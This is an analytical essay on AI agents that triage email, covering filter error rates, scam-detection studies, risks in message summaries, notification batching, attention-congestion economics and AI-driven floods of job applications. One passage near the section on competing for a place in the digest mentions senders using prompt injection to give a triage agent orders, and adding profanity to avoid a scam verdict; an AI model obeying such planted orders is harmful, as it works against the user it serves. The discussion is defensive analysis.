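Lucca's study shows the same trade-off with real mail. In that inbox, 68 emails needed a reply or some other action, and 119 were noise. The trained classifier ignored 12 of the 68 and left 4 noise emails in the inbox. Lucca then chose a new threshold, treating a missed email as ten times as bad as a noise email left in the inbox. Misses fell to 7, but the noise emails left in the inbox rose to 33.

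That is about six extra noise emails for each one rescued, or three minutes of reading at 30 seconds each. This seems worthwhile in that sample, where about half of the emails were noise. If the same error rates held on the day with 20 wanted messages among 1,000, the looser threshold would rescue one or two of them and let in about 240 more unwanted ones. Each rescue would then require about 80 minutes of reading. An agent tuned on a quiet inbox therefore needs new settings when a flood begins.

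Accuracy on individual labels was a poor predictor of how many emails a model would miss. Gemma 4 26B was less accurate than the classifier on every label, yet it ignored only 3 of the 68 emails. However, it left 40 noise emails in the inbox and created 19 useless tasks, against 2 for the original classifier. Under Lucca's ten-to-one weighting, Gemma had a slightly lower weighted error total than the classifier with its new threshold, but the sample was too small to establish a real difference.

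The classifier sometimes labelled an email both as noise and as needing a reply. Asking the owner about these emails instead of ignoring them cut the misses at the new threshold from 7 to 4 and took only four questions.

### Tests of scam detection

A scam detector can miss a scam, leaving the user with one more unwanted and possibly dangerous message. It can also flag a legitimate message as a scam, in which case the user may never see a message they wanted.

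Malik and colleagues tested four systems on 1,500 emails, about half of them phishing. The best was Jev, a model that returns a choice and a confidence value instead of text. It caught 98% of the phishing emails but also flagged about 290 of the 760 legitimate ones, so an agent that discarded everything Jev flagged would lose 38% of legitimate mail. The systems received only details such as the sender, the subject line and the number of spelling errors, so an agent that reads whole messages should do better. The dataset came with no explanation of how its emails were labelled.

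Results for scam texts are more encouraging, at least for some models. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) used 175,430 scam messages collected from Reddit and a one-sentence prompt asking each model whether the text looked like a scam. LLaMA 3.3 missed 6.9% of the scams and flagged 0.5% of harmless messages. GPT-5 missed 18.8%, and a model trained specifically to detect fraud flagged 60.2% of the harmless messages. GPT-5's interface also gave no verdict on almost 4% of the scams because they contained profanity or other content it would not process. An agent needs a rule for messages that get no verdict, since a sender can easily add profanity to try to avoid one.

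All the models did worst on "wrong number" scams, which open with a seemingly harmless message to the wrong person. The harmless messages in that test were ordinary conversations that look little like scams, so the models were less likely to flag them wrongly. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) used a harder set of 76 harmless conversations that begin the way scams do. Its system wrongly flagged five of them, or 6.6%, including two of the ten wrong-number conversations. With so few examples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 14%.

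The model an agent uses can greatly affect how many harmless messages it flags. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), one commercial model wrongly flagged 38 of 1,426 harmless messages, while Gemini flagged 351, or about a quarter. A user who switches models, or whose supplier does so without notice, could start losing mail that used to arrive.

### Learning one person's priorities

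Some of the information an agent needs isn't in the message. Lucca asked two people to label 60 of the emails without seeing the existing labels, which the inbox's owner had reviewed. Agreement was measured with kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two people scored 0.81 and 0.86 against the existing labels on the type of message, but only 0.15 and 0.05 on whether an email needed a reply. Eighteen emails needed a reply according to the existing labels, and each outsider marked five.

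A model that reads only the text will probably have the same difficulty. The trained classifier had an advantage because it learned the owner's habits. When Lucca scored the systems against the outsiders' labels instead, the classifier no longer ranked first on urgency or on whether an email needed a reply, needed action within 48 hours or was noise. So even an agent that follows written instructions should learn from its user's corrections, particularly about which people deserve an answer.

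Following instructions is also harder when they involve several steps. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 206 tasks in an invented office mailbox, such as creating project folders and moving the right messages into them. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed only 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its individual operations ran without an error. It passed eight of nine folder tasks but only three of 17 that required coordinating a longer workflow. These models are well behind the current ones, and some tasks called for tools or data that the test didn't provide, so the overall pass rate is weak evidence of what agents can do now. Still, an activity log without errors doesn't show that an agent completed its task correctly, because an operation can run without an error on the wrong message.

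### Getting it right every time

Newer models also make fewer mistakes on simple tasks, but they don't always repeat their successes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

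The exam's error rates aren't those of a typical inbox, because it doesn't test mail and its designers built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. But an inbox does present the same task repeatedly in slightly different words, so a user who tests an agent on one fraud alert from the bank, and sees it arrive, can't be sure that the next one will. Images, such as a photographed bill, may be riskier to leave to the agent than plain text, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text.

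Lucca found similar variation in email sorting. Gemma 4 26B scored 77.4%, 80.0% and 79.1% in three runs on the same emails, at a setting meant to minimise randomness. When given the same email again, Jev almost always repeated its label, but it repeated its exact probabilities for only 15 to 40% of emails. If a message is close to the delivery threshold, a small change in probability can determine whether the user sees it.

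Small error rates also add up over a day. If a user receives 20 wanted messages a day and the agent's mistakes are independent, an agent with 95% recall delivers all 20 on only 36% of days. At 99% recall, this rises to 82%. To deliver all 20 on nine days out of ten, the agent would need a recall of about 99.5%.

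## What do summaries and delayed delivery save, and what do they lose?

An agent that has decided to deliver a message can still save the user's attention by shortening it or holding it for a few hours. But even when the filter was right to let the message through, the user can lose something important if the summary omits a condition or the message arrives after its deadline.

### What a summary leaves out

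Suppose a landlord writes, "I can send a plumber on Thursday, but only if you confirm by noon tomorrow. This is the third time I've asked." An agent might shorten this to "Landlord can send a plumber on Thursday." The summary is accurate but omits the condition, the deadline and the landlord's irritation. A tenant who reads only the summary has no reason to reply by noon.

The tenant can't tell that the summary left out a deadline, because it looks just like a summary of a message that had none. Opening the original would reveal the deadline but use up the time the summary saved. A message that a filter wrongly withholds at least stays unread in a folder, whereas a user who has read a misleading summary believes they have dealt with the message.

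A plain summary can help by removing a message's tone, which takes away some of the pressure to respond. "FINAL NOTICE" in red capitals is harder to ignore than "Company asks for payment". But removing the tone also removes the signs that a friend is upset.

A summary can also hide who is asking. In Lucca's inbox study, at least three of the six systems misread each of the five emails from clients as an ordinary request or update. An agent that summarises the text alone may likewise write "Marco asks for a call" without mentioning that Marco is a client.

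On the other hand, a summary can bring out something that the original buried. Gmail's AI Inbox showed a reviewer for Android Authority a warning about unauthorised parking from the reviewer's apartment complex. The email's subject line, "A new post has been added to the wall", gave no hint of the warning. Email summaries are now widely available. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* announced free summaries of long email threads for everyone in January 2026. *Google takes first steps toward an AI product* (Munis, 2026) reports that Gmail had more than three billion users at the time.

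### How often summaries go wrong

In January 2025 Apple suspended its AI summaries of news alerts after repeated errors. In one case, some readers saw a false report that Luigi Mangione, accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The false headlines appeared next to news organisations' logos, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, so readers could easily mistake Apple's words for the publisher's.

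Apple kept the summaries for other apps but put them in italics. It later brought the news summaries back in iOS 26, and heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* reported that testers of the early versions still got odd results. Users who turn them on see a red warning that "summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines" (Pixel Envy, *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*).

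Apple's model also tends to fill gaps in a text with invented associations. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) gave it 900 ambiguous social scenarios to summarise, and it did this in 15% of them, compared with 6% for a Google model a third of the size.

Inventions like the Mangione alert are less common than omissions. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had 28 models summarise 1,800 conversations. GPT-5 kept the most key facts but still left out 18% of them, while less than 4% of its statements were unsupported by the conversations.

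The customer-service conversations in that test are the closest to email, at about 270 tokens each. They averaged about ten key facts, of which GPT-5 lost 9%, or nearly one per conversation, and GPT-4o lost 20%. In long meetings, GPT-5 lost 19% and GPT-4o lost 63%. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and were told only to summarise the conversation. An agent given its user's priorities might be better at choosing which facts to keep.

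Summaries also tend to make claims sound more certain or general than the original did. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. A typical error turned a result about the patients in one trial into a statement about patients in general. Three of the models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. When models and expert human writers summarised the same medical articles, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models. Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds compared with a simple request for a summary. Summaries by Claude models, however, did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect.

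The problem persists in much newer systems. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined research reports in which AI agents drew conclusions from many documents. A language model scored how far each conclusion went beyond the evidence in its cited documents. It rated about a quarter of the conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol as materially overstated, roughly half of those by Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% of those by Gemini Deep Research.

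Research reports are a harder task than a single email, but merging several messages into a digest involves the same kind of work. If one neighbour can make Saturday, another probably can and a third hasn't checked, the summary "The neighbours are meeting on Saturday" reads smoothly but is wrong, because only one of them is definitely free.

Readers are less likely to suspect such errors when a summary is well written. In Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues' *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people ranked summaries without knowing who or what had written them. They placed the human-written summaries above those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in 66% to 90% of comparisons. The human summaries scored higher for information and faithfulness, but the raters found those by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent. Most people can't have a professional writer summarise their inbox,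 so this comparison matters mainly as evidence that a summary can read well and still leave out a lot.

Errors in dates are especially dangerous in summaries of mail. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), a language model checked 103 summaries and gave 23 of them less than a perfect score for faithfulness. The researchers then read those 23 and found that wrong dates or a wrong order of events were one of the three main types of error, often in summaries that were otherwise largely accurate.

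### When is a summary good enough?

A message that takes 30 seconds to read might have a summary that takes five, which saves 25 seconds. Let *q* be the chance that the summary hides or distorts something that would have changed what the user did, and *L* the resulting loss, measured in time. Relying on the summary makes sense when

*q* × *L* < 25 seconds.

If a mistake would waste ten minutes, the user can accept a *q* of about 4%. If it would waste ten hours, *q* has to be below 1 in 1,440. Most of the facts that summaries omit would make no difference to the user, so *q* is lower than the error rates above, but those rates give no reason to think it is close to 1 in 1,440. For messages about money, health, work or the law, the agent should therefore use a summary only to help the user find the original. The agent needs a rough idea of the stakes, as it does for the delivery threshold.

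A second model could check the first one's summaries, but it would catch some errors better than others. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) found GPT-5 good at detecting when a summary had skipped part of a conversation or distorted someone's viewpoint. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an older Llama model were all poor at detecting when a summary had changed the meaning.

An AI's explanations may make people less likely to catch its errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI-generated answers about documents. Those who also saw a language model's explanation accepted more of the answers, and caught fewer of the errors, than those who had only the original document. This suggests that an agent should copy the sender's own sentence wherever there is a date, a price or a condition, and link to the rest. Senders can also corrupt a summary by hiding instructions in a message, but all the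 errors above occurred without such an attack.

### Fewer interruptions

Delay saves attention in a different way. The user reads the same messages, but in a few sittings instead of dozens of interruptions.

Kushlev and Dunn (2015), in *Checking email less frequently reduces stress*, asked 124 adults, about two-thirds of them students, to check their email three times a day for one week and as often as they could for another. Half did the weeks in the opposite order. Participants reported checking 4.7 times a day in the restricted week and 12.5 times in the other. Their average daily stress was 1.46 in the restricted week and 1.55 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 4. The difference was 0.37 standard deviations by the study's measure, but only 0.09 points on the scale. Looking back on each week as a whole, participants remembered no difference.

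The study measured many outcomes, and stress was one of the few that changed, so chance may have played a part. It recruited people who sometimes felt overwhelmed by email and had some freedom over when to read it. They received only about 16 emails a day, and the number they answered was about the same in both weeks.

Participants who had agreed to check their email three times a day still checked it nearly five times. In UBC Psychology's *Checking your email less can help reduce stress*, Kushlev said that people find the temptation hard to resist. An agent that holds the mail would make it easier to resist.

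In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) tested four notification schedules on 237 smartphone owners in India. After a normal week, an app delivered each participant's notifications on one of these schedules for two weeks: as usual, every hour, three times a day (at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm), or never. Participants could still open any app to look for messages.

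Three batches a day reduced stress by about half a standard deviation compared with the usual stream. People also felt more attentive and productive, and unlocked their phones about a third less often. Hourly batches made almost no difference, except that people felt less interrupted.

Participants who got no notifications were 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations more anxious than the control group and no more attentive. They felt that they were missing important notifications, which may have been as distracting as the notifications themselves. Those who got three batches also felt this, but their anxiety did not clearly rise. The app held back notifications regardless of importance. An agent that let urgent messages through might cause less worry if its user trusted it to recognise them.

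These benefits may not last. Wijngaards, Pronk and Burger (2022) found in *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?* that the effects of batching email wore off after two weeks. They recommend batching only where it suits the job and the employer's expectations about response times. Batching also does little against a flood of messages, because it doesn't reduce the time needed to read them.

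### Time saved on email

The best evidence on time comes from a much larger trial of an assistant that summarises and drafts email but doesn't delay delivery. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave about half of 7,137 workers, chosen at random, access to Microsoft 365 Copilot. In Outlook, Copilot could summarise long email threads, point out messages that needed a response and draft replies.

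In Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues' *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), workers had been spending 11.7 hours a week on email, and access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours, or 11%. That average includes many people who seldom used it. For workers who used it in at least half of the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours, or 31%. They replied to about as many email threads as before, and no more slowly.

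The replies suggest that people didn't save time by neglecting their mail. But the researchers saw records of activity, not the messages, so they couldn't tell whether a misleading summary had caused anyone to miss something. Three of the four authors work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

The study's measure of email time may also exaggerate the saving. It counted an email session as continuing until the worker had gone 15 minutes without opening another message, so someone who glanced at one email every ten minutes would appear to spend the whole day on email. Copilot users grouped their email into fewer sessions, which would lower the total even if they read for just as long. Being interrupted less often is still a benefit, but it is different from spending less time reading email.

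Regular users gained almost four hours a week in email-free blocks of at least half an hour, and spent about 50 minutes less on email outside working hours. Much of the freed time probably went to other work. Time in meetings didn't fall, and workers didn't complete noticeably more documents. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report, suggests that when AI makes meetings more effective, workers are as likely to move more work into them as to clear their schedules. Dillon and colleagues also cite research from Denmark that found no measurable effect of AI chatbots on hours worked or pay.

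Agents have improved a lot since that trial. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a test of office tasks, found that the best models had almost stopped sending information to the wrong address, a common error in early 2024, but still sometimes misread the data they had looked up. A current assistant might therefore save more time than Copilot did, but people who use it for more of their mail would also depend more on it to read that mail correctly.

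### Real and invented deadlines

Delivering a message late can protect the recipient from a deadline that exists only to hurry them. A shop whose sale "ends tonight" every week will still offer the same price tomorrow. The two-hour deadline that the Chinese lender's AI callers set wasn't firm either.

Other deadlines still apply when the recipient ignores them. Someone who misses a court date or the last day for an appeal may lose the case, and the other side usually can't restore the lost right even if it wants to. Job offers are harder to judge, since an employer can extend the deadline but may have another candidate waiting.

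An agent can check who controls a deadline and what happens when it passes. It can search old mail for earlier "last chances" from the same sender, read the contract, or look up the case with the court. Scammers invent court dates too, so the agent should find the court's contact details without relying on the message. If the sender has set false deadlines before, the new one is more likely to be false, but it could still be real.

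Suppose an insurer emails a user at 8:10 on Tuesday morning, offering $6,000 to settle a claim. The offer is open for 48 hours, but the user's agent sends one digest a day, at 8:00, so the offer first appears in Wednesday's digest, with 24 hours and 10 minutes left. If the user skips that digest, Thursday's leaves only 10 minutes. If the digest omits the deadline and includes only "Insurer offers $6,000 to settle your claim", the user may put off the decision until the weekend, after the offer has lapsed.

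How long could the agent safely have held the email? Let *D* be the time left when it arrives, *T* the time the user needs to decide and respond, and *R* the longest the user might take to open a message once the agent delivers it. The longest safe delay is

*D* − *T* − *R*.

If the deadline is 48 hours away, and the user needs 24 hours to consult a lawyer and may take 12 hours to open a message, the agent can hold the message for at most 48 − 24 − 12 = 12 hours. A daily digest can hold a message for almost 24 hours, so it is too slow. The three daily batches in the Indian trial would just meet the limit, since the longest gap between them was 12 hours overnight. To apply the formula, the agent has to read every message on arrival and identify the deadline correctly, even if it delivers most messages later.

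The insurer may be bluffing about the deadline. Suppose the user would expect to get $4,000 if the offer lapsed, which is $2,000 less than the insurer is offering. Even if the agent thinks there is only a 10% chance that the deadline is real, missing it would cost the user $200 on average, far more than a minute's interruption. The agent should therefore tell the user at once.

But the user doesn't have to decide immediately. The agent can show the original text and exactly when the offer expires, say whether anything besides the insurer's word supports the deadline, and suggest deciding on Wednesday evening, after a call to the lawyer. With the user's permission, it can also ask for another week. If the insurer agrees, the deadline wasn't firm, and if not, the user still has most of the two days. These steps don't settle whether holding out would bring a better offer, which is a question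 of bargaining.

The agent also has to track the legal time limit for taking the claim to court. That limit usually keeps running while the two sides talk, so an insurer that readily grants repeated extensions may be using up the time left to sue.

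## How do senders respond when people use filters?

An effective filter changes what senders earn from each message, so it also changes how many messages they send and what they write. In *Information Congestion* (2003), the economists Simon Anderson and André de Palma worked out much of the logic long before language models could write the messages. They treat a person's attention like an open fishing ground, where every sender who uses some of it leaves less for the others and doesn't bear the loss this causes them.

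### A model of a crowded inbox

The model has one recipient and a large number of possible senders, each with one message. Senders are ranked on a scale from 0 (most profitable) to 1 (least profitable), and the sender at position *n* earns π(*n*) if the recipient examines the message. Sending a message costs γ. The recipient can't judge a message before opening it, so they examine a random selection of size φ, measured as a fraction of the number of possible senders. If there are 1,000 possible senders and φ is 0.1, the recipient examines up to 100 messages.

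If a share *n* of the senders send, the recipient examines any given message with probability φ/*n*. More senders join until the marginal sender, the last one to join, only just covers the cost:

(φ/*n*) × π(*n*) = γ

Suppose π(*n*) = 1 − *n*, so the best sender earns 1 and the worst earns nothing. The equation then gives *n* = φ / (φ + γ).

| Attention φ | Sending cost γ | Share of senders who send | Share of messages examined | Average profit per examined message |
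|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 67% | 15% | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 80% | 25% | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 95% | 10.5% | 0.52 |

When a recipient reads twice as many messages, this attracts more senders, and the number of unread messages rises slightly. When the cost of sending falls to a tenth, nearly every potential sender writes. The newcomers are less profitable than the existing senders, so the average profit from each message read falls.

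The recipient also chooses how much to read, and continues until the effort of opening one more message equals the average benefit of a message. If less profitable senders also tend to have less useful offers, cheap sending lowers that average and the recipient reads less. A higher sending cost can therefore lead people to read more of their mail.

Anderson and de Palma describe a "Gresham's law of junk mail", in which offers that are profitable for the sender but of little use to the recipient drive out more useful offers with thinner margins. In the extreme case, recipients expect so little that they stop opening messages, and the channel stops working.

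Congestion causes four kinds of loss. Senders pay for messages that nobody examines, and recipients spend time on messages about things they don't want. When a recipient misses a message they would have wanted, they lose its benefit and the sender loses the profit.

### Sorting, opting out and gatekeepers

Real recipients glance at the envelope or the subject line first. *Information Congestion* has a section on this kind of triage, in which the recipient throws out whatever is plainly of no interest and picks at random from a "Maybe" pile. If a share *P* of the messages reaches that pile, the condition for the marginal sender becomes

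φ/(*P* × *n*) × π(*n*) = γ.

When *P* is a quarter and the other numbers are as in the first row of the table, the share of senders who send rises from 67% to 89%. So a filter that discards three quarters of the mail on sight attracts more mail. Senders lose nothing when the filter discards an offer the recipient would have refused anyway, and the offers that survive have a better chance of getting attention. This result assumes that every sender's message is equally likely to survive, and a filter that mostly discarded messages from bad senders would discourage those senders.

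Anderson and de Palma also consider opt-outs such as the US Do Not Call list, which lets people refuse telemarketing calls. They add a nuisance cost, which differs from person to person, for every message that arrives, read or not. Letting people opt out is better than banning the messages altogether, because senders and the people who stay in both gain from them. But more people opt out than is best for society, because they ignore the profit that senders lose. An opt-out is better than unrestricted access only if the nuisance it prevents outweighs the lost benefits. This calculation includes telemarketers' profits, so someone who puts little weight on those profits will view opting out more favourably.

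A gatekeeper is a company that owns the channel and charges senders for access. It would remove congestion entirely, because senders pay more for a message that is sure to get attention. In the example with φ at 0.1 and γ at 0.05, it would set the full price of sending at 0.9 and admit only the top tenth of senders. The average profit per examined message would rise from 0.67 to 0.95. But the gatekeeper ignores the nuisance to recipients, and it selects the senders who can pay the most, who may not have the most useful offers. Anderson and de Palma compare this with letting each person set their own price for access, an idea related to attention bonds. The gatekeeper gives a better overall result when the nuisance is moderate, but personal prices work better when it is small or very large.

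### Sending more than once

The model limits each sender to one message. This is reasonable if a second message wouldn't be profitable, but in the worked example it would be. With a 15% chance of being read and a sending cost of 0.05, the most profitable sender would gain from sending seven messages if the others didn't react. At a cost of 0.005, it would gain from sending 28. The sending cost would have to rise to about 0.22, more than four times the original figure, before a second message stopped being profitable.

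Anderson and de Palma's *Shouting to Be Heard in Advertising* drops the limit of one message per advertiser. The more profitable advertisers then send more messages to get noticed, which adds to the clutter, and much of the profit is spent on getting attention. All the advertisers would prefer that everyone sent fewer messages, but none gains by being the only one to stop. Raising the cost of sending can therefore make all of them better off.

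### Competing for a place in the digest

The assumption that recipients examine messages at random also fails for a triage agent, because it can read everything. The limit is then the space in the digest that the user reads. An agent can recognise and ignore repeated copies of a message, so repetition alone may stop working. Senders then have more reason to change what they write.

If the agent ranks messages by how likely the user is to want them and how much the user would lose by missing them, a sender can try to raise both estimates. It might refer to an earlier conversation that never happened, or invent a deadline. When many people's agents run on the same public model, a sender can also test a hundred drafts on that model and send only the one that scores highest. A sender can go further and use prompt injection, which means writing a message that tries to give the agent orders.

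In the earlier example, an agent lets through 19 wanted messages and about 20 unwanted ones a day. If the digest has room for 20 messages and the agent ranks them no better than chance, about ten wanted messages get in. If unwanted mail then grows tenfold, only about two do. A real agent should rank messages better than that, but the user still faces the same choice between a longer digest and more missed wanted messages.

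### Can good filters make junk unprofitable?

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, describes a more hopeful outcome. Agents could resist puffery and nudges, and pass on only what their users would find useful. As demand shifted to better offers, firms would have more reason to improve their products and less reason to work on persuasion. Poor messages would become unprofitable, so fewer people would send them.

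A filter can make a campaign unprofitable, but that depends on how much each message costs to send. Suppose a sale earns the sender $100 and one in 10,000 people who see the message buys. Each message seen is worth one cent. Having a model write a separate 200-token message for each person costs 0.2 cents at $10 per million tokens, so the sender breaks even if 20% of the messages get through. A filter that lets 2% of these messages through would end that campaign. But if the sender reuses one text and pays only 0.01 cents per copy, it breaks even at 1%, and the campaign stays profitable despite the same filter.

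The effect also depends on why a message is unwanted. Hardly anyone wants a scam, so a good filter takes away most of the scammer's income. But a few people do want an advertisement for left-handed golf clubs, and an agent that finds them makes the advertisement more worth sending to everybody, as in the triage version of the congestion model. Accurate filters could therefore reduce fraud while increasing the total number of messages. People without good agents would notice the increase much more than people with them.

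Shahidi and colleagues expect firms to design content specifically to influence agents, as some already do for language models, and to hide prices in more sophisticated ways. They also warn that easy-to-send job applications could flood employers, and that platforms may have to charge for posts.

The history of email spam gives each side some support. The 2008 version of *Information Congestion* cites estimates that spam made up 55% to 80% of all email, and describes a network of 35,000 hijacked computers that could send ten billion messages a day. When filters learned to recognise words such as "Viagra", spammers misspelled them, padded their messages with innocent text or put the offer in an image. Filters improved enough to keep email usable, but spammers didn't give up, and legitimate messages still end up in spam folders.

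### What AI did to job applications

Hiring offers better evidence, because job platforms record who applied, what they wrote and who got the work. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) compares applications for small coding jobs before and after the release of ChatGPT, using 2.7 million applications from the online marketplace Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024.

The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. Employers hired about as often as before, so each application's chance of success fell to 45% of its earlier level. The tool cut the average time workers spent on each application from 1.47 minutes to 1.08. But if those averages hold for all applications, the total time workers spent applying for each job rose from about 43 minutes to 68.

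Applications also became less informative. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score how closely each one was tailored to the job advertisement. Before ChatGPT, making an application one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids averaged about $149. Tailoring took effort, and workers who did it were more likely to complete the job successfully. After ChatGPT, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted success. Among applications written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had on average taken less effort.

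To estimate what this does to hiring, Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market with written applications that revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and wages fell by 5%. Employers lost almost nothing, because lower pay made up for weaker hires. The simulation describes an extreme case, not what has happened since. In the market it was based on, reputation and work history explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, and employers with better records of past work would depend less on written applications.

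Cui, Dias and Ye studied the same marketplace and found that workers used its AI tool for 17% of all cover letters after the tool launched. Their results also suggest that tailoring is now a weaker predictor of who will get the job. Similarly, in the theoretical model in *Performance Manipulation* (2026), stronger candidates still stand out through their own effort while AI is weak, but once it is strong enough, everyone submits work of the same apparent quality.

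Writing help does not always make applications less informative. In a field experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, found that help with writing a résumé raised the chance of being hired by 8%, with no sign that employers had lost a useful signal. The tool corrected text that people had written themselves rather than producing new applications, which may have made their real strengths easier to see. SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026) describes experiments at Tilburg University in which recruiters from large Dutch companies judged cover letters. ChatGPT improved the letters but not the writers' chances, because it mostly polished the generic parts, while the recruiters were looking for personal motivation and clear writing.

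Employers can flood jobseekers too. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment in which an online labour market offered randomly chosen employers an AI-written first draft of their job advertisement. These employers were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but the number of hires didn't rise. Some of the extra advertisements came from employers with little intention of hiring, and the text was more generic, so jobseekers found it harder to tell which jobs were serious. The time jobseekers wasted was worth six times as much as the time employers saved.

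An earlier version of the study, Wiles and Horton's *More, but Worse* (2024), covers 181,962 new employers and reports 106,565 additional applications that led to no additional hires. Each employer had a good reason to accept the draft, since others bore most of the consequences.

### Volumes when both sides use AI

By 2026, AI was common on both sides of hiring. Burleigh (2026), in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*, cites a 2025 survey in which 99% of hiring managers used AI somewhere in the process. Another survey found that 63% of American jobseekers had been interviewed by an AI. LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, told a conference that employers now face a "sea of applicants" who "look pretty similar". He said jobseekers were sending out 30% more applications than before the pandemic.

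Most other figures also show growth. Past the Bots' *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026) reports data from the personnel software company Workday showing that the median filled job attracted 69 applicants, up from 58 a year earlier. About 84% of jobseekers said they had used AI in their search. Past the Bots sells résumé checks, so it has an interest in describing a flood. According to HR Dive, the recruiting software firm Employ counted an average of 258 applications per job in 2025, up from 207 in 2024.

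But BioSpectrum Jobs' *AI Is Reshaping Early Career Hiring Expectations, New ICIMS Data Reveals* gives figures from a third software firm, iCIMS, in which applications were down 10% in April 2026 and the average open job had only 31 applicants. These firms serve different employers and count different things, so the levels are hard to compare. The direction of change probably also varies by industry.

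Besides AI, a weak job market may also have contributed to the growth. Burleigh notes that American job openings had fallen to a five-month low and that hiring was close to its lowest level in almost ten years, excluding the pandemic. People who can't find work apply for more jobs, whether or not they use software to do it.

Applications have risen faster than the time it takes to fill a job, which stayed at about 60 days in Workday's data and fell from 68 to 64 days in Employ's, so employers must be spending less human time on each application. Some do this by adding interviews run by AI, as Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) describes. These interviews take employers almost no effort to hold, but applicants now have to get through an extra step.

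### Who receives the diverted load?

Protecting some people can increase the pressure on others. The Do Not Call list, which opened to everyone in June 2003 but took effect in stages, provides some evidence of this. Telemarketers had to stop calling the first wave of registered people on 1 October, while later registrants had to wait about three months (HKUST, 2017). In *Privacy and Marketing Externalities*, Goh, Hui and Png found that where first-wave registrations were 1% higher, later registrations were 3.1% higher. They think telemarketers may have increased their calls to the people who remained.

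*Should we set up do not call for person-to-person calls?* (Hui, 2014) explains why telemarketers might call people more if they stayed off a do-not-call list. The list separated people who had no interest in telemarketing from people who might be interested, which made the second group more attractive to call. In the congestion model's worked example, if the people who remain are twice as profitable to contact, the share of senders who write to them rises from 67% to 80%. The study tracked registrations rather than calls, so the extra calls are an inference.

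Displacement should be weaker where the whole campaign is automated. A call centre in 2003 had a limited number of staff, so a call not made to one household could go to another. Software can contact both, so blocking it at one address frees almost no capacity to contact others. But many frauds still need a person at the end, such as the caller who offered to clean up a flooded inbox. When agents block the opening messages to their users, these callers have more time to target people without agents.

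Senders will also focus on unprotected people if those people are easier to persuade. Executives and researchers may well get agents first, as in Gwern's plan. If the people left without agents are mainly old, poor or unfamiliar with technology, senders will make more money per person, and their messages will probably become more manipulative.

Widespread protection could help people without agents by making whole campaigns unprofitable. In the example with the $100 sale, suppose that agents block every message to their users and the sender can't tell who has one. The campaign with individually written messages then loses money once more than 80% of people are protected, while the one that reuses a single text stays profitable until 99% are. A sender who can find out who has an agent will leave those people off the list and keep messaging everyone else.

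Filtering also harms genuine senders. Cawley (2026), in *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people*, reports a survey in which 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates because they took them for AI. The mistake could still be rare, since the figure counts recruiters rather than candidates. In research from the software firm Employment Hero, described by Edmunds (2026) in *Applicants 'ghosted' as AI floods job market*, 44% of workers said that an employer had stopped replying to them during a job search. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, in which participation was about a quarter lower when people learned that AI would do the matching.

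Newcomers have the most to lose when recipients stop trusting what strangers write. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) models an employer who can see credentials and work history but has to infer other qualities from material that applicants can polish. If the applicants' effort counts as a loss, the best hiring rule gets closer to using credentials and work history alone as applicants differ more in how easily they can polish the material. An employer who ignores that effort may still ask for the material, and applicants can then put in almost as much effort as the job is worth to them without changing who gets it.

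Qian and Yu propose that the employer accept people with strong records without asking for extra material, while some of the others could choose to qualify through a demanding application. This still gives talented people without a record a way in, but it serves fewer of them as applicants differ more in how well they can polish an application.

A triage agent that relies on its user's contact list has a similar effect. It lets messages from known senders through easily, but a stranger with a good reason to write has to overcome the suspicion caused by other strangers' messages.

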